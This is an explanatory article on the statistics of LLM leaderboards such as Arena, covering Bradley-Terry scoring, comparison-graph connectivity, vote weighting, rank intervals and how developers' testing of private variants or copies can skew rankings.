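The spectral gap, written λ₂, measures how well connected the whole graph is, whereas effective resistance describes a single pair of items. Its definition assigns each item i a number v_i, with the numbers summing to 0 and their squares summing to 1. The spectral gap is the smallest possible sum of (v_i − v_j)² over all comparisons, where i and j are the two items compared. It is also the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix. It is 0 if the graph is disconnected, and small if only a few comparisons connect some group of items to the rest.

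In the A-B-C chain, the spectral gap is 15. Another 1,000 A-B votes leave it at 15, while ten A-C votes raise it to 30. Weighting each comparison by its information, p(1 − p), makes the gap account for lopsided matchups too. Bong and Rinaldo use this weighted gap to predict, before anyone votes, whether Ford's condition will hold. For d items, if the weighted gap is at least 2 ln d, the condition fails with probability at most 2/√d. With 400 models, a weighted gap of 12 keeps that probability to at most 10%. That requires at least 48 evenly matched comparisons for every model, and more if the graph has weak links.

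In October 2026, Han, Luo and Xu, in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026), published an error bound that combines the two measures. Let R_ij be the effective resistance between items i and j, and let n now be the number of items. With probability at least 1 − 1/n², the error in every estimated score difference is at most

C × [√(R_ij × ln n) + (ln n)²/λ₂]

where both R_ij and λ₂ use the information weights and C depends on how far apart the best and worst items are. The √R_ij part is ordinary noise, which is larger for poorly connected pairs. The part with λ₂ covers an additional error that arises because the logistic function is curved. This additional error doesn't necessarily shrink when only the pair in question gets more votes.

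Han and colleagues then apply the bound to a graph in which each pair has its own probability of being compared. They prove that all estimated score differences converge to their true values as n grows, provided that n times the smallest of these probabilities grows faster than (ln n)². The other probabilities can be arbitrarily uneven. Many earlier results required all pairs to have similar probabilities of being compared, or limited the ratio between the most-compared and least-compared items.

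Comparing some pairs more often than the minimum does no harm, because extra comparisons can't raise any effective resistance or lower the spectral gap. An uneven graph is therefore at least as well connected as one in which every pair has the minimum probability of being compared. On a leaderboard, heavy voting on popular models doesn't by itself spoil the scores of the others, and the least-compared pairs determine whether the guarantee holds.

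The guarantee assumes that outcomes are independent, that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on them, that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, and that the range of true scores stays bounded as items are added. Real leaderboards can violate most of these assumptions, since one person may cast many votes, a site may choose matchups based on earlier results, and preferences may not fit a single scale. Retired models are never compared with new ones, so the smallest probability of comparing a pair is 0 and the result for random graphs no longer applies. The bound for a fixed graph can still apply if models that overlapped with both groups keep the spectral gap large enough.

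The theorem also doesn't give usable margins of error, because its constant is unspecified and its guarantee describes what happens as the number of items grows. A test by Han and colleagues shows how loose the bound can be. They took a network of 124,005 professional tennis matches between 1,076 players, who had each played between 21 and 1,503 matches, and simulated new results from known scores. Even with the constant set to 1, the λ₂ part of the bound would allow errors of about 24 units, or more than 4,000 points. For the nine pairs of players they examined closely, the additional error averaged only 2% to 10% of the standard error. Ordinary 95% intervals based on effective resistance contained the true difference 93.6% to 96.4% of the time, even though four of the nine pairs had never met. Because the simulated results came from a Bradley-Terry model, the test covers the effect of an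 uneven graph but not of a wrong model.

Those intervals can miss the true value too often for the items with the most comparisons. In a simulation with 8,192 items, Han and colleagues gave 20 items many more comparisons than the rest. The average error in the estimated difference between two of these items fell from 0.34 to 0.039, or from 59 points to 7, but their 95% intervals contained the true difference much less than 95% of the time. The noise had become so small that the additional error was no longer negligible by comparison.

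They also derive a formula for an extreme case, in which raters compare two popular items with all the others but never compare the others with each other. With 427 models and 20 votes for each of these matchups, each popular model would receive 8,500 votes. If the popular models' true scores were 241 points apart, the formula implies that the estimated gap would be too large by about 6.5 points on average, with a standard error of 5.7. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true gap about 79% of the time. Han and colleagues leave a general correction for this bias to future work.

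### Sharing evidence across task categories

A leaderboard with many votes overall can still have sparse data once the votes are divided by task. Fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each category uses only that category's votes. Fitting one to all categories together uses every vote but assumes that the language models rank the same in coding as in creative writing.

Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, propose a compromise. They arrange the scores in a table with a row for each task category and a column for each model. Within each row, the usual Bradley-Terry formula applies. The table has low rank, which means that a few shared traits explain all its entries. With three traits, the score of model m on task t is

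s_tm = a_t1 × b_m1 + a_t2 × b_m2 + a_t3 × b_m3

where the b values describe how strong the model is on each trait and the a values describe how much the task draws on it. The fitting procedure learns the traits from the votes, and they need not match any skill that people would name. A vote on a coding prompt can then improve a model's estimated math score, to the extent that coding and math draw on the same traits.

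With ten categories and thirty models, separate fits have 290 free numbers to estimate, while a rank-3 table has 108. The procedure splits the comparisons into three parts and uses the first to fit a rough table, with a penalty that favors low rank. It then holds the task values fixed and re-estimates each model's traits from the second part, taking each opponent's strength from the rough table. Finally, it re-estimates each task's values from the third part. The later steps matter because the rough table is accurate only on average, and one badly estimated score near the cutoff can change which models make the top five.

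Li and colleagues tested the method on 81,150 comparisons among the 30 most frequently compared models in a public Arena dataset. The comparisons span ten task categories, with an average of about 19 votes per pair of models in each category. They used the rankings from separate fits to all the data as the reference, then tried to recover each category's top five from random subsets.

| Comparisons used | Share of top five missed, low-rank table | Share of top five missed, separate fits |
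|---|---|---|
| 1,623 | 58% | 65% |
| 4,057 | 46% | 53% |
| 8,115 | 36% | 43% |
| 16,230 | 29% | 33% |
| 40,575 | 22% | 20% |

With 8,115 comparisons, sharing reduces the average number of missed models from 2.1 in five to 1.8 in five. Based on interpolation between the rows, separate fits would need about 6,300 comparisons to do as well as the low-rank table does with 4,057. These gains are useful but modest. Sharing helped more in simulations with 50 tasks and 50 models, where the true table had exactly the rank that the method assumed. With 16,000 comparisons, it cut the proportion of missed models from 48% to 24%.

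At half the data, the separate fits do slightly better. Real scores probably don't follow three traits exactly, and more votes don't remove the resulting error, but they do reduce the noise in separate fits. The test also favors separate fits here because the reference ranking was made with separate fits, and half of its votes are in the subset. The choice of three traits, however, favors the three-trait fit, because Li and colleagues made it by examining the full reference table, where three traits accounted for more than 94% of the variation. An analyst with only the sparse data would have less information for choosing the number of traits.

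The low-rank method helps more when the goal is to establish a rank with confidence. Li and colleagues calculated ranges of possible ranks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in all ten categories at once. With half the data, the low-rank method settled whether the model belonged in the top ten in 74% of cases, compared with 27% for separate fits. With all the data, the figures were 87% and 61%. The low-rank ranges were narrower, averaging 6.7 ranks instead of 9.1, but they contained the reference rank slightly less often, in 95.8% of cases instead of 100%. In math, however, separate fits gave the narrower range when all the data was used.

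The statistical guarantees behind these ranges assume that every category, and every pair of models within it, gets a roughly similar share of the comparisons. This is much stricter than what Han and colleagues require for a single ranking. Sharing also can't make up for a new model's lack of votes, because the method must estimate that model's three trait values from its own comparisons, though this is easier than estimating ten separate scores. A model that is unusually good at one kind of task may be underrated there, because the shared traits reflect how strengths tend to go together in other models.

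## Weighting comparisons when some models are compared more often

Extra votes on popular pairs don't distort the other scores when the Bradley-Terry model holds. If it doesn't hold, no single scale can reproduce the results of every matchup, and the fitted scores depend most on the matchups with the most votes. The extra votes can then change which model ranks first. Weighting the votes lets the analyst decide how much each matchup counts.

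### Inverse-frequency weights

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS proposed giving each vote a weight of 1/P, where P is the probability that the site picks that pair of models for a battle. The weighted scores are those that maximize

Σ_t (1/P_t) × ln(L_t)

where P_t is the probability of picking the pair in vote t, and L_t is the chance that the scores give to the outcome of that vote. If a pair has a 1% chance of appearing in any battle, each of its votes gets a weight of 100. At 0.1%, each vote gets a weight of 1,000. Only the ratios between weights affect the scores.

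An analyst who doesn't know P can use the pair's observed share of all votes instead, as Moondra, Lanka and colleagues did with public Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026). Each of a pair's n votes then has a weight proportional to 1/n, so every pair has the same total weight, whether it has one vote or a thousand. The fit depends only on the share of battles that each model won in each pair.

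### How sampling changes a ranking

The three models with circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of battles, get equal scores if every pair is compared equally often. If a site instead collects 1,000 votes on A against B but only 100 on each of the other pairs, maximum likelihood ranks A first, C second and B last, with 62 points between neighbors. These scores imply that A beats B in 67% of battles, close to the true 70%. They also imply that A beats C in 59% of battles, but the true figure is 30%.

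The standard error of the 124-point gap between A and B is about 11 points, so the 95% interval, about 102 to 146, excludes a tie. The order would have been B, A, C if the site had concentrated on comparing B with C, and C, B, A if it had concentrated on comparing C with A. With inverse-frequency weights, each A-B vote counts one-tenth as much as each of the others, and the three models tie again.

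Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, prove a result that explains what the weighted ranking measures. If every pair is equally common, Bradley-Terry scores fitted to unlimited data rank models by their average win rate against all opponents, even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. At the maximum, each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ_j p_ij = Σ_j 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

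Here p_ij is model i's true win rate against model j. We can count each model as its own opponent, with a 50% chance of winning, because this adds the same amount to both sides. The right side is then the same increasing function of s_i for every model, so a higher average win rate means a higher score.

The proof also covers a site that draws the two models in each comparison independently but draws some models more often than others. The models drawn more often then count for more as opponents. This doesn't change the order if better models do at least as well as worse ones against every opponent, but it can if preferences are circular. In the example, drawing A and B ten times as often as C would produce the same 10:1:1 split of votes.

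### Does the Bradley-Terry model hold on Arena?

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on 1,493,621 Arena battles between 129 language models. They split the battles randomly into halves and used one half to estimate extra traits for each language model. If Bradley-Terry were exactly right, adding these traits would improve its fit to the other half only by chance. Traits that can represent circular preferences did improve the fit (p = 0.001).

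With so many votes, a test can detect departures that are too small to matter. When Tang and colleagues predicted each vote from earlier ones, a method that allows for circular preferences had an average error (log loss) of 0.6611, slightly worse than Elo's 0.6607. Circular preferences therefore seem weak in these data.

The model can also fail without a cycle when voters differ. Suppose half of the voters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time. If Bradley-Terry holds for this group, they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. The other half are indifferent between all three. Across all voters, A beats B in 70% of battles, B beats C in 70% and A beats C in 74%. On a single Bradley-Terry scale, the first two figures would imply 84% for the third. The fit puts A 294 points above C if the site never compares the two, and 226 points above if it compares all three pairs equally often.

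Moondra and colleagues found evidence of such differences in about 89,000 votes on 52 models. When they fitted a separate ranking for each language family, the top five models in the overall ranking moved by an average of 5 to 14 places. Some of this movement is probably noise, because a few votes can produce extreme scores in a small language group. But the Bradley-Terry model can be wrong for a mixed population even if it describes each group well.

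### The cost in precision

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the unweighted fit needs no correction. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note that scores fitted to all votes at once converge to the true scores when such scores exist. In that case, weighting only makes the scores less precise.

The effective sample size shows the loss. It is the number of independent, equally weighted votes that would give the same precision:

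(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 900 votes of weight 1 and 100 votes of weight 9, the effective sample size is 1,800² / 9,000, or 360. The 1,000 weighted votes give as much precision as 360 equally weighted votes, because just 100 votes carry half the total weight.

Weighting reduces precision more for some pairs than for others. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, the Bradley-Terry model holds, and the site again has 1,000 votes on A-B and 100 on each other pair. Weighting raises the standard error of the A-B gap from 10.7 to 17.9 points, which is like losing 64% of the votes. The standard error of the A-C gap rises only from 25.1 to 26.2 points. Weighting gives a new model's votes more influence but adds no information, so it doesn't make the poorly measured gap more precise.

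Weights have no effect in a comparison graph without loops. If A and C have each been compared only with B, the fit can match both observed win shares exactly, however the two comparisons are weighted.

### Capping the weights

Inverse-frequency weights can become extreme on a leaderboard. In Arena's autumn 2026 text table, the least-compared model had 819 votes and the most-compared had 194,909. If each model's votes were spread evenly over the other 426 models, these two would have about 2 and 458 votes per opponent. A vote on the first would then weigh more than 200 times as much as a vote on the second.

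Analysts often cap such weights, which reduces noise but brings back some of the bias from uneven sampling. Suppose a model has 900 battles against one opponent, which it beats 70% of the time, and 100 against another, which it beats 50% of the time. If the two opponents count equally, its true average win rate is 60%. The table compares three weights for votes from battles with the second opponent, when votes from battles with the first have a weight of 1. The typical error is the root mean square error, which combines bias and noise, in percentage points.

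| Weight per rare vote | Effective sample size | Average estimate | Typical error, 1,000 votes | Typical error, 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted) | 1,000 | 68.0% | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| 5 (capped) | 576 | 62.9% | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| 9 (full weight) | 360 | 60.0% | 2.6 | 8.3 |

The last column has a tenth as many votes in the same nine-to-one split. Full weighting is the most accurate with 1,000 votes, because noise is small and bias matters more, but the cap gives the smallest error with 100. The best cap therefore depends on the amount of data and on how much win rates differ between opponents, which the analyst may not know. Choosing the cap before looking at the ranking prevents the analyst from setting it to favor a particular model.

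### Robust standard errors

A vote of weight 9 is still one vote. Software that treats it as nine would count 1,800 votes in the earlier example instead of the equivalent of 360, and its standard errors would be less than half the correct size. Robust standard errors, also called sandwich standard errors, avoid this mistake. They take the variances of the scores from

H⁻¹ V H⁻¹

H and V are matrices with a row and a column for each model except one, whose score the analyst fixes at 0. Each vote contributes to the entries for its two models. For a vote with weight w, the size of the contribution is w × p(1 − p) in H and w² × (y − p)² in V, where p is the fitted chance that the first model wins and y is 1 if it wins and 0 if not. H measures how precisely the votes determine the scores, and V measures how much the votes scatter around the predictions. If every weight is 1 and the Bradley-Terry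 model is correct, H and V are nearly equal and the formula reduces to the ordinary variance, H⁻¹.

The other common method is the bootstrap, which draws many random samples of votes, with repeats allowed, and refits the scores each time. Chiang and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations and on 213,576 real votes. The intervals were often almost identical. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable in small samples, and slightly narrower in large ones.

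Neither method corrects the scores themselves. In the circular example, the sandwich standard error for the unweighted gap between A and B is also about 11 points, so the interval still excludes a tie. The interval correctly describes the uncertainty about the best-fitting score gap, but only for that particular mix of battles.

### Arena's reweighting

On 23 July 2025, LMArena announced "an improved reweighting scheme" that weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. It explained that new models start with few votes and that retired models can't collect more. It also announced that day that it had replaced bootstrap intervals with a formula that accounts for the weights.

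LMArena acknowledged that reweighting increased the variance of the scores and widened the confidence intervals, so more intervals overlapped and more models tied in rank. The effect was larger where models had fewer votes, as on the leaderboard for questions about images.

LMArena later released Arena-Rank, the open-source program that computes its leaderboards. The release post lists reweighting as a feature, but neither the post nor the documentation gives the formula. In the documentation's example, the program receives only the names of the two models and the winner of each battle. It could use these to calculate how often each pair appears, but not the probabilities that the site used to choose the pairs.

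That difference matters if both the sampling and the win rates change over time. Suppose a site hosts the same number of battles in each of two months. X and Y meet 900 times in the first month, with X winning 60%, and 100 times in the second, with X winning 40%. Weights based on the pair's overall frequency count all 1,000 votes equally and give X a win rate of 58%, while weights based on the pair's sampling probability in each month count the two months equally and give 50%.

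### Is the reweighted score unbiased?

Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, overstates the effect of reweighting when it says that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased." A narrower version of this claim is true.

The narrower version applies most directly to win rates. To estimate A's win rate against B, Chiang and colleagues record 1/P for each battle in which A beats B and 0 for every other battle, including those between other models. The expected value of the average over all battles equals A's true win rate against B. Bradley-Terry scores are guaranteed to converge, as votes accumulate, to the scores that best fit the true win rates with every pair counted equally, but they can still be biased in small samples.

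Both results require every pair to have some chance of being sampled, because weighting can't make up for a pair with no votes. Arena doesn't meet this requirement. Its policy requires at least one publicly available model in every battle, so two unreleased models are never compared. Retired models are also never compared with models that arrive later.

An example from Tang and colleagues shows how much missing pairs can matter. It has five players with a clear order from best to worst. Player 2 beats player 3 in 60% of games and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. But only four of the ten possible pairs play: 1 and 2, 2 and 4, 3 and 5, and 4 and 5. Player 3 wins 99% of games against player 5, while player 2 wins only 70% against player 4. Players 4 and 5 are about even against each other. With unlimited data, the fit puts player 3 about 644 points above player 2.

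Inverse-frequency weights don't help here, because the four pairs that do play are already equally common. Tang and colleagues also simulated 10,000 games and calculated bootstrap intervals, following Chatbot Arena's procedure. The intervals for players 2 and 3 were far apart and in the wrong order. The example proves that such a reversal is possible, but its win rates are extreme, so it doesn't show that Arena's rankings contain one.

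The guarantee also assumes that the votes within each pair come from the right mix of prompts and voters. Inverse-frequency weights multiply all of a pair's votes by the same number, so they can't change the pair's win share. When Arena began counting battles within direct chats, LMArena found that voters in these battles favored the response on the left. They also favored models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Pair weights could not have corrected for these effects. LMArena corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula.

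Even when every pair has been sampled and there are no such effects, equal weight per pair is only one possible target. If a developer adds an exact copy of B to the circular example, A beats two of its three opponents and C loses to two of its three. With equal weight per pair, A's rating is then 35 points above those of B and its copy, and C's is 35 points below them, although nobody's preferences have changed. If a model on a leaderboard of 427 had been compared with every other model, equal weighting would give its ten closest rivals only about 2% of the total weight in its rating. Someone choosing between the top ten models might prefer to give more weight to comparisons among those ten.

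Chiang and colleagues also describe a score that doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It averages the log-odds of winning along chains of matchups that start from a reference model. If Bradley-Terry is correct, this gives the same scores as the standard fit. Otherwise, the ranking doesn't depend on how often each pair plays, but it can depend on the choice of reference model, which is also arbitrary. In the circular example, the ranking is B, A, C if A is the reference, and C, B, A if B is.

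Analysts can check how much the weights matter by fitting the scores with and without them. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the two sets of scores should differ only by noise. A larger difference shows that the model is wrong in a way that affects the ranking, and the matchups that the fitted scores predict worst show where it fails. Agreement is less informative, because both fits can have the same error from pairs that were never compared directly.

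## How public leaderboards rank models with few or unequal votes

Leaderboard readers mostly look at ranks, and a model's rank can depend heavily on how many votes it has. Arena originally set a model's rank at 1 plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. This is the best rank the intervals allow, so the rule favored models with few votes, whose intervals tend to be wider.

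In November 2025 the company, then still named LMArena, changed the rule. LMArena acknowledged that the old one had given high ranks to models with uncertain scores, such as new arrivals. Each model now has a raw rank, which is its position when models are sorted by score, and a rank spread, which runs from its best rank to its worst:

best rank = 1 + number of other models whose lower endpoint is above this model's upper endpoint

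worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper endpoint is above this model's lower endpoint

The table applies both rules to five invented models.

| Model | Score | Interval | Old rank | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 ± 5 | 1,495–1,505 | 1 | 1 | 1–1 |
| B | 1,485 ± 4 | 1,481–1,489 | 2 | 2 | 2–4 |
| C | 1,475 ± 10 | 1,465–1,485 | 2 | 3 | 2–5 |
| D | 1,468 ± 4 | 1,464–1,472 | 3 | 4 | 3–5 |
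| E | 1,455 ± 30 | 1,425–1,485 | 2 | 5 | 2–5 |

E has the lowest score, but the old rule ranks it level with B and ahead of D. If more votes narrowed E's interval to ± 5 without changing its score, the old rule would move it from rank 2 to rank 5. Similarly, on Arena's text leaderboard, the model with the fewest comparisons scores one point less than the model with the most, but the old rule would rank it 25 places higher.

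LMArena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that definition B and D are tied, although B's whole interval lies above D's. Scores and intervals are a better basis for comparing two particular models. Two models can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. For example, if two scores have independent errors and intervals of ± 10 points, a gap of more than about 14 points is significant at the 95% level, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 20.

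Arena also requires a minimum number of votes. In May 2025 it tested public models until they had 3,000 votes, or fewer if the confidence interval on a model's score was narrow enough to separate it from its neighbors. New models were five times as likely as ordinary ones to appear in battles until they reached 3,000 votes, according to LMArena (2025). Under the policy in force in October 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes and "typically more." With 1,000 votes in even matchups against opponents whose scores are known, the interval is about ± 22 points.

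### Who gets the votes

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's policies favored a few large developers. They combined several data sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, focusing on January 2024 to April 2025. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after a Cohere model seemed to get fewer battles than proprietary models. Arena published a reply disputing many of their claims.

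The researchers estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. Arena replied that open models made up 40.9%, and that the researchers had reached a figure of 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama. The paper gives 8.9% as the share of 41 fully open-source models, a separate category. Adding the open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Even so, the 83 open-weight models averaged only 0.36% each.

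Part of the imbalance comes from how Arena chooses models for battles. Singh and colleagues found that on some days a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of battles, while no model from Reka, a small developer, ever exceeded 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for visitors.

Extra battles narrow a model's confidence interval, but they don't raise its score if the Bradley-Terry model holds. They could raise it indirectly if the developer trains on the conversations. Singh and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. An AI judge then compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when trained without Arena data, 42.7% with 30% Arena data, and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge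 test, fell slightly.

Arena objected that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge does not represent its leaderboard. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how many points a developer would gain on the leaderboard. It does show that training on Arena conversations helps with Arena-style prompts. Live prompts also overlap with old ones. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

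### Testing many variants before release

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels. A policy published on 1 March 2024 allowed this and let developers receive the results privately and withdraw the model (LMSYS, 2024). Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They identified the developers by asking the anonymous models who made them, so some attributions may be wrong.

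They called this an unstated policy that benefited selected developers. Arena pointed to its March 2024 rules and said that any developer could test as many variants as its systems could handle. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Anonymous testing was therefore already publicly known, but Arena did not explicitly state that every developer could test several variants until May 2025, after the dispute.

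A developer that tests many variants and releases the best one benefits in two ways. One is the winner's curse again, since the top score is partly luck. Suppose a developer tests 50 identical copies of a model, each with 3,000 votes in even matchups. Each score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of the 50 will be about 14 points too high on average. Arena's estimate for 50 tests and 3,000 votes is about 11 points.

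The other benefit comes when the variants really differ, because the winner then tends to be a better model. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with different scores, but their paper reports inconsistent gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. If scores are normally distributed, these figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and the gain does depend almost entirely on that choice.

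Arena also argued that helping developers find their best model is good. This seems right for someone choosing a model, since a real improvement belongs in the score. But the resulting ranking is less fair as a comparison of developers. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a developer that tested several variants outranked one that entered only a single model, even though the first developer's models were worse on average.

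The researchers also ran a small test on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. Each interval was about ± 21 points, so identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. The result therefore doesn't indicate a fault in the scoring, but it shows that ordinary noise can move a model past four others. Two variants of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Their intervals also overlapped, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

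Arena's main defense was that the lucky excess disappears as new votes arrive. If the votes from testing still count, the fraction of the excess that remains equals their share of all votes. After 3,000 test votes and 2,000 new ones, 60% remains, or about 9 of the 14 points. After 27,000 new votes, 10% remains.

In May 2025 Arena said it would mark a score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The "preliminary" tag that LMArena introduced on 18 September 2025 covers every model that was tested anonymously and then released. It stays until the model has "enough fresh votes," but the policy doesn't give a number. The tag alerts readers to selection but doesn't correct the score. Leaving out the test votes would immediately remove the part of the score that came from lucky results in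 testing. Arena has restricted votes in a similar way at least once. In July 2026 it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward, without giving a reason.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) added another use for the tag. A developer can have a score listed before a model's official release if visitors can already chat with the model on Arena. The score is preliminary until the release, which must follow within two weeks. The developer must also confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

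Llama 4 shows why that confirmation matters. Meta entered a version on Arena that was customized to appeal to human voters, and Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the public version. More votes on the customized version would have made its rating more precise but would not have measured the model that users could download.

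### Retiring old models

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. About 80% of proprietary models were retired or inactive, compared with 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones. Arena did not dispute these counts in its reply. It promised to mark retired models clearly, and its policy now provides for a public list of them.

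Retiring a model can distort scores if the prompts change afterward. In one of the researchers' simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one type of task but only 20% of the time on another. If battles switch from the first type to the second halfway through, B wins 55% of its battles with D overall, a lead of 35 points. If D is retired at the switch, B's record against it stays at 90%, a lead of 382 points. Reweighting pairs can't correct this. In the full simulation, with four models and a more gradual change of tasks, retiring D changed the order of all four.

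The prompts on Arena do change, and the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. However, the researchers invented the win rates in the simulation, so it shows how an error could arise but not how large such errors are on Arena. Their simulation of sparse comparisons has the same limitation. In that simulation, restricting which models could be compared with each other put four of seven models in the wrong order. The researchers warn that retiring models could disconnect Arena's comparison graph, but they don't show that it has.

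Arena keeps a model's votes after retiring it. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, tested the effect of deleting a model and all its votes from a public Arena dataset with 57,477 votes on 64 models. When they deleted the model with the most influence on the ranking, which had taken part in 6.2% of the battles, 28 of the remaining models changed places, one of them by 10 ranks. Removing models with many connections to others had the largest effects. Keeping a retired model's votes avoids this loss of information, though the votes may become outdated.

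### Entering several copies

A developer can benefit from luck without private testing. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that openly entering an exact copy of a model can improve a developer's chance of ranking first, even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. This effect requires only noise, whereas earlier examples of copies changing a ranking relied on circular or conflicting preferences.

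In their setup, every pair of models gets the same number of votes, and developers want to rank first on certain leaderboards, such as the overall one or one for open-weight models. Adding a copy of a model gives its developer another chance at a lucky score, which Hays and colleagues compare to a lottery ticket. It also gives every other model a new opponent, which shifts all the scores a little and can help or hurt the developer. They prove that this shift becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair, so the benefit of the extra chance outweighs it.

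The result applies when the copied model has a real chance of ranking first, but the developer could still miss first place with all its models. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each developer ranks first 10% of the time. If one of them enters five copies instead, it ranks first 5/14 of the time, or about 36%. If one model is clearly better than the rest, it will rank first almost every time given enough votes, and copying a weaker model gains nothing.

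Hays and colleagues then estimated the gains under realistic conditions. They treated Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as true, simulated votes, and added one to five copies of each model in turn. On the coding, expert and multi-turn leaderboards, which averaged fewer than 30 votes per pair, a single copy could raise a model's best rank by about eight places on average. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, where pairs had more votes. The very best and worst models gained almost nothing, partly because fewer models have scores close to theirs.

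Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant it tests. That would show readers how many attempts a developer made, but copies would still help the developer. All the copies in this analysis are already public, and the developer gains as long as readers look only at its best rank.

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, which requires each developer to rank its own models. The leaderboard fits scores as usual, then gives each model the lowest fitted score among itself and the models its developer ranked above it. Cohere's two identical Aya copies scored 1,069 and 1,052. If Cohere had ranked the higher-scoring copy first, both scores would stand. If it had ranked the other copy first, both would get 1,052. Either way, Cohere's best score would be that of the copy it ranked first. Since Cohere couldn't know which copy would be luckier,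 submitting a second copy would give it no advantage on average.

A small advantage can remain because a copy also changes the other models' scores. Hays and colleagues prove that this advantage shrinks toward zero as the numbers of models and votes grow. In their simulations the average gain was close to zero, but a few models rose by up to about two places. The rankings also became more accurate when developers ranked their own models correctly, because this added information missing from the votes.

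But developers may not know the correct order. The gain in accuracy shrank as the simulated developers made more mistakes, and eventually became a loss. Developers may also have reasons to give the wrong order. Suppose a company has a proprietary model and a slightly weaker open-weight model that could lead the open-weight leaderboard. If the company ranks the proprietary model first and that model scores low by chance, the open-weight model's score falls too. The company can avoid this risk by ranking the open-weight model first.

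Hays and colleagues offer two variants of the method to address these problems. One applies a developer's ranking only where the confidence intervals overlap, so a mistaken ranking can be corrected with enough votes. The other adjusts scores separately within each leaderboard. This removes the reason to protect the open-weight model, but it can put the same two models in different orders on different leaderboards.

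Neither variant stops a developer from entering one copy, waiting for its score, then entering another and ranking it above the first, and repeating this until one scores well by chance. The analysis also assumes that every pair of models gets the same number of votes, which isn't true on Arena. Under its policy in October 2026, Arena still allowed developers to test multiple variants of a model and didn't ask them to rank their own models.

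### Removing a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes one would have to remove to change a leaderboard's top model. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, they used a formula to estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models. They removed the votes with the largest estimated effects, fitted the scores again, and checked whether the order had changed. The changes they report are therefore real, but removing a smaller set of votes might also have changed the order.

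The table shows their results for datasets with human judges. The last column uses Arena's old interval-based ranks, under which several models could share first place. It gives the number of votes removed before any model joined or left the first-place group.

| Dataset | Votes removed to change the top score | Votes removed to change the group in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (general chat) | 2 of 57,477 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
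| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench (80 fixed questions) | 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were losses by OpenAI's GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models. Removing them moved it ahead of another version of GPT-4. Such upsets have the most influence because they differ most from the predicted results, but each one still has only a small effect. If a model has 5,000 battles that each provide 0.2 units of information, removing a loss that had a predicted probability of 5% raises its score by about 0.17 points. Two votes can therefore change the leader only if the top two models have almost equal scores.

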